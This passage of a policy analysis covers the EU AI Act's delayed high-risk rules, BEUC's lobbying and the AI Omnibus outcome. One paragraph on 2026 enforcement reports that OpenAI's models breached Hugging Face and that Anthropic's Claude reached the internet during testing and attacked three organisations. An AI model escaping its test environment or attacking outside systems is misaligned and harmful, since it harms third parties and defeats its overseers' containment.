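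However, many European companies also wanted a delay, including those behind the Champions letter, and they presumably knew their own interests. BEUC could reply that a delay would save these companies some compliance costs while benefiting their American suppliers more, but it offers no figures for either.

Who benefits from a delay depends on which rules the EU delays. Most providers of the largest general-purpose AI (GPAI) models are American or Chinese, with Mistral the obvious European exception, so pausing the GPAI rules would have helped mainly foreign companies. The high-risk rules also apply to European banks, employers and makers of medical devices. BEUC's argument is therefore strongest for the GPAI rules, but by February 2026 these already applied and the dispute was about the high-risk rules. BEUC's other argument about competition, that a delay penalises companies that had already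 spent money on compliance, is more convincing for the high-risk rules.

### The allies and their interests

The organisations that signed the July letter agreed on the dates but cared about different parts of the Act. EDRi and CDT Europe work mainly on fundamental rights, including people's rights against the state, a remit that goes well beyond consumer protection. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, is more concerned with the most advanced models. Corporate Europe Observatory mainly studies lobbying and had also complained to the Ombudsman about an alleged conflict of interest in the drafting of the Code.

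ANEC represents consumers in standard-setting and has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. It therefore knows the process firsthand, but it also has a stake in how others see its work there. According to the Commission, the EU gives ANEC operating grants averaging about €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards.

BEUC also counts lawmakers among its allies and cites a Financial Times report about MEPs who warned against "dangerous" moves to water down the AI rules. But an MEP can oppose weaker rules and still accept a later date, as McNamara did.

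BEUC's most unusual ally was TIC Council, the association of companies that test, inspect and certify products, which published a statement called "Let the Clock Run". BEUC cites it to show that industry, too, opposed a pause. TIC Council's members sell conformity checks, so they would earn money sooner if the high-risk rules started on time, but this interest is limited because the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems do the assessment themselves. TIC Council's support shows that industry was divided, but it is little evidence of whether the companies that have to comply were ready.

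The coalition was smaller in September 2025, when 31 organisations wrote to Virkkunen and EU leaders about the member states that had not yet named their supervisory authorities. MLex's *Civil society organizations urge swift implementation of EU AI Act* (2025) reported the letter on 23 September. EDRi and CDT Europe signed it, but BEUC, ANEC, The Future Society and Corporate Europe Observatory did not. The letter repeated July's demand not to delay or reopen the Act, so BEUC's absence does not mean it disagreed.

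In the letter, which epicenter.works published, the signatories blame both governments and the Commission. Like CDT Europe at its round table, they argued that talk of a pause slowed the appointment of authorities, and added that the missing authorities then became a reason for a pause. They were right that the lack of authorities made the Act's prohibitions hard to enforce. But they said the same about the GPAI obligations, which the AI Office supervises and could not enforce until August 2026 anyway.

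## What was decided: general-purpose rules on time, high-risk rules postponed

### The refusal of July 2025

The Commission rejected a pause on 4 July 2025, one day after the companies published their letter. "There is no grace period, there is no pause," spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters. According to IAPP, Regnier said the Commission was legally obliged to keep to the Act's deadlines.

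BEUC and its allies sent their joint letter five days later, so it cannot have caused the refusal. BEUC may have argued against a pause in private before then, but the Commission's legal reasons are enough to explain the refusal. Only Parliament and the Council could change the date, the Commission had no proposal ready, and the GPAI obligations were four weeks away.

The refusal also did not rule out all delays. Regnier indicated that the Commission might still put off the Code of Practice until the end of 2025. Another spokesperson said "all options remain open" for the simplification package due later that year, which left room to postpone the high-risk rules.

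The GPAI obligations began to apply on 2 August. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reproduces the Commission's announcement from the day before. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code that summer. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Mistral had asked for a two-year pause only weeks before signing, but it apparently found the finished Code workable, or at least preferable to proving its compliance another way.

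By the summer of 2026, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models had signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers over GPAI models also took effect on schedule, on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists three new reporting channels. Whistleblowers can report providers confidentially, companies that build on a GPAI model can report its provider, and the public can complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

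The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

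Two incidents that summer were the first real test of the rules. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could even recall a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Regnier also called the Act "fully enforced", which was wrong because the EU had postponed the high-risk duties only weeks before.

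In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

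It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models at the time. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised this doubt. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

Even so, the incidents are a good argument for having kept the GPAI date. The two-year pause that the Champions letter requested would have delayed the GPAI obligations until August 2027, leaving the AI Office with none to enforce in 2026. A pause of a few months, until the Code was ready, would have made little difference.

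Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs.

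### The Commission's proposal for high-risk systems

BEUC objected to the second postponement before the Commission had officially proposed it. On 12 November 2025, after press reports about the Commission's plans, BEUC (2025) wrote to Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection. It opposed stopping the clock, dropping companies' duty to ensure AI literacy, and extending small firms' exemptions to somewhat larger ones.

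A week later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which contained all three changes. The start of the high-risk duties would depend on whether standards or other compliance tools were available. Once the Commission confirmed that they were, providers of systems in sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, would have six months to comply, and makers of products with built-in AI, such as medical devices, would have twelve. Without that confirmation, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

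Agustín Reyna, BEUC's director general, called the package "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" in BEUC's *EU’s plan to simplify digital laws to benefit mainly large companies* (2025). Much of this criticism was about the Digital Omnibus, the companion proposal on data and privacy.

BEUC connected the two proposals in *Consumer views on Digital Omnibus proposals*, a letter to the member states' ambassadors dated 16 December 2025. It was concerned that companies would be able to train AI on personal data without consent while the high-risk safeguards were still on hold. The concern about timing is reasonable, though the high-risk rules would cover only some of the AI systems trained on such data.

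In February 2026 BEUC still wanted the Commission to reconsider the delay. If the delay went ahead, BEUC said, any extension should be "unconditional, strictly limited in time, and non-renewable", and labelling of AI content should start on the original date.

### Fixed and conditional dates

Companies find it hard to plan around a conditional date. Under the Commission's proposal, a maker of recruitment software could not have known whether its duties would start in the spring of 2027 or at the end of the year. After the Commission's confirmation, it would have had six months to finish the work. A fixed date lets it schedule tests and agree terms with suppliers well in advance, but the date stays the same if the standards are late again. The conditional version would have given only limited protection against further delays to the standards, because the duties would have started on the final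 dates with or without them.

The final law fixed the start dates at the latest ones in the Commission's proposal. The proposal's conditional delay was less certain for consumers but could have been shorter. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties for credit scoring would have started on 1 September 2027, three months earlier than they will now. Any confirmation before 2 June 2027 would have brought these duties forward. That was possible, as the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of 2026, but they had already missed one deadline.

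A fixed date also prevents anyone from postponing the law by working slowly on the standards. BEUC suspected companies of doing this, so its preference makes sense. But its fallback also led to the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

The demand for a "non-renewable" extension was harder to meet, because Parliament and the Council can amend their own laws, so a clause against further delay would not have helped much. The law has no such clause, but they did write in its recitals, the explanatory part, that the Commission should have the compliance tools ready in time "to avoid further delays".

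### From the March positions to the final law

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament agreed its own on 26 March. BEUC's *AI Omnibus*, a two-page paper published in April for the negotiations, describes both positions. The Commission had proposed to abolish the public registration of systems that companies themselves classify as not high-risk, but the Council and Parliament both wanted to keep it. Parliament also wanted to keep an AI literacy duty for companies and to require labels on AI-generated content by November 2026.

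Parliament, however, wanted to narrow the Act's scope by removing many products with built-in AI from its direct requirements. BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026) warned that these could include toys, smartwatches and medical devices.

Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May that kept toys and medical devices in the Act but removed machinery. Parliament approved the law on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. Until the May deal, companies could not be sure that the August date would move, and those that had prepared for it had spent money earlier than necessary.

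The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The regulation does not identify who was responsible for the late standards.

The second reason is that member states were slow to name their authorities, so they helped cause the delay they approved in June. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Civil society groups had warned in a September 2025 letter to Virkkunen that missing authorities would become a reason for a pause.

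### What BEUC asked for and what it got

| Issue | BEUC's position | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk dates | No delay to August 2026 (sensitive uses) and August 2027 (products) | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Type of delay | If there is one, unconditional and non-renewable | Fixed dates, but no bar on another delay |
| Labelling of AI content | August 2026; in April, November 2026 | August 2026, but providers of existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
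| Registration of self-exempted systems | Keep it, with full details | Kept, with fewer details |
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure that staff know enough | Companies must support staff's learning but need not guarantee any level |
| Machinery | Keep it under the Act's high-risk rules | Separate AI requirements under machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |

On labelling, BEUC came within a month of what it had asked for in April. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period. The final law cut this to four months, from August to December, as its recitals say, although the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* says three. The grace period applied only to the machine-readable marks that help others detect AI content. Companies that publish deepfakes have had to disclose them since 2 August.

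The registration requirement is now weaker. A company that exempts its own system must still enter it in the EU database and name the legal condition it relies on, but it no longer has to give a short summary of its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. BEUC had wanted enough detail for the public to check whether an exemption was legitimate, and the summary was the most useful part for that. Authorities can still ask for the company's full assessment.

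BEUC argues that the machinery sector's own rules were not designed with AI risks in mind. But the law requires the Commission to add AI safety requirements to those rules, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Consumers could end up with similar protection if the Commission writes these requirements well. BEUC has more reason to worry about the Commission's power to limit the AI Act's requirements for products where other laws already offer equivalent protection. The Commission must specify where they do by August 2027, and may then set the limits. The law forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, but much will depend on what the Commission considers equivalent.

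BEUC also failed to stop two changes that the table leaves out. Mid-sized companies get some of the simplified procedures and lower maximum fines previously reserved for small ones. Providers of any AI system or model may now use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. BEUC wanted lawmakers to reject this power or limit it to exceptional cases. The law sets conditions, including that other data would not be enough, but companies will largely judge for themselves whether they meet them.

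The law also added a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. In April BEUC had asked for a careful assessment, because a badly drafted ban might affect open-source GPAI models. The final text covers systems made for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. In June BEUC welcomed the ban as long overdue.

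BEUC's overall verdict was negative. *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), its reaction to the May deal, acknowledged that the negotiators had "blocked the most harmful proposed changes", but Reyna called the result more complex and less effective. It is hard to tell how much BEUC contributed to the improvements. It had asked for several of them, but so had other organisations, and Parliament and the Council both already agreed with it on registration in March.

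After the Council's vote, BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that consumers might use high-risk systems for "several more years" without the expected protections. That overstates the delay itself, which is sixteen months for sensitive uses and twelve for products.

### Systems sold before the new dates

For some systems, however, the delay will last much longer, because the AI Omnibus moved the cut-off for exempting systems already on the market along with the start dates. BEUC had explicitly opposed this in April.

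The new law also specifies that if a company sells one unit of a system before the cut-off, the exemption lets it keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. For example, a firm that sells its recruitment software to one employer in November 2027 could sell the same version to hundreds more in 2028 and later.

The exemption matters less for software that companies redesign often, because a significant change ends it. But it gives companies a reason to release a product shortly before the deadline and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make it safer. This is probably the delay's most lasting harm to consumers. Lawmakers could have given companies time to prepare new products without a later cut-off, by postponing the duties but still requiring systems sold after August 2026 to comply by December 2027.

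### What changed for general-purpose models

The AI Omnibus did not postpone the GPAI obligations or change the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Under a small change to the provisions on codes of practice, the Commission can no longer turn a GPAI code into generally binding rules, but it must still assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result.

In a larger change, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, such as a large AI company's own chatbot. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect business premises in the EU, make a company's promises legally binding, and impose periodic penalties on companies that do not cooperate. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, such as law enforcement and border control.

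BEUC had supported stronger powers for the AI Office on condition that it got enough resources. The law provides for "adequate resources" but sets no amount, and leaves the decision to the normal EU budget procedure.

### Did the delay solve the problem?

Critics on both sides were unhappy with the result. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, argued on Verfassungsblog in September 2026 that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only given itself more time. Unlike BEUC, Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so postponing the rules does not solve the main problem.

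In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that the 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies Politico interviewed commonly saw the EU's wider simplification programme as too slow, costly and complicated. The interviews covered many laws besides the AI Act, so they are weak evidence of whether companies wanted more time for the high-risk rules.

Raposo is right that a new date does not by itself make compliance easier. Whether the extra time helps depends on what the Commission and the standards bodies finish before December 2027. There has been some progress. In November 2026 the Commission was collecting comments on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out, and it planned to accept them until 15 January 2027. The Advisory Forum that BEUC and its allies asked for in July 2025 now exists. At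 its second meeting, on 16 November, it elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two chairs.

But the law itself allows some guidance to arrive late. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, only three months before the first high-risk duties start. That is longer than the nine days GPAI providers had with the template for their training summaries in 2025, but still short for a small company that has to set up a monitoring system. It could lead to the same complaints that started the debate in 2025.
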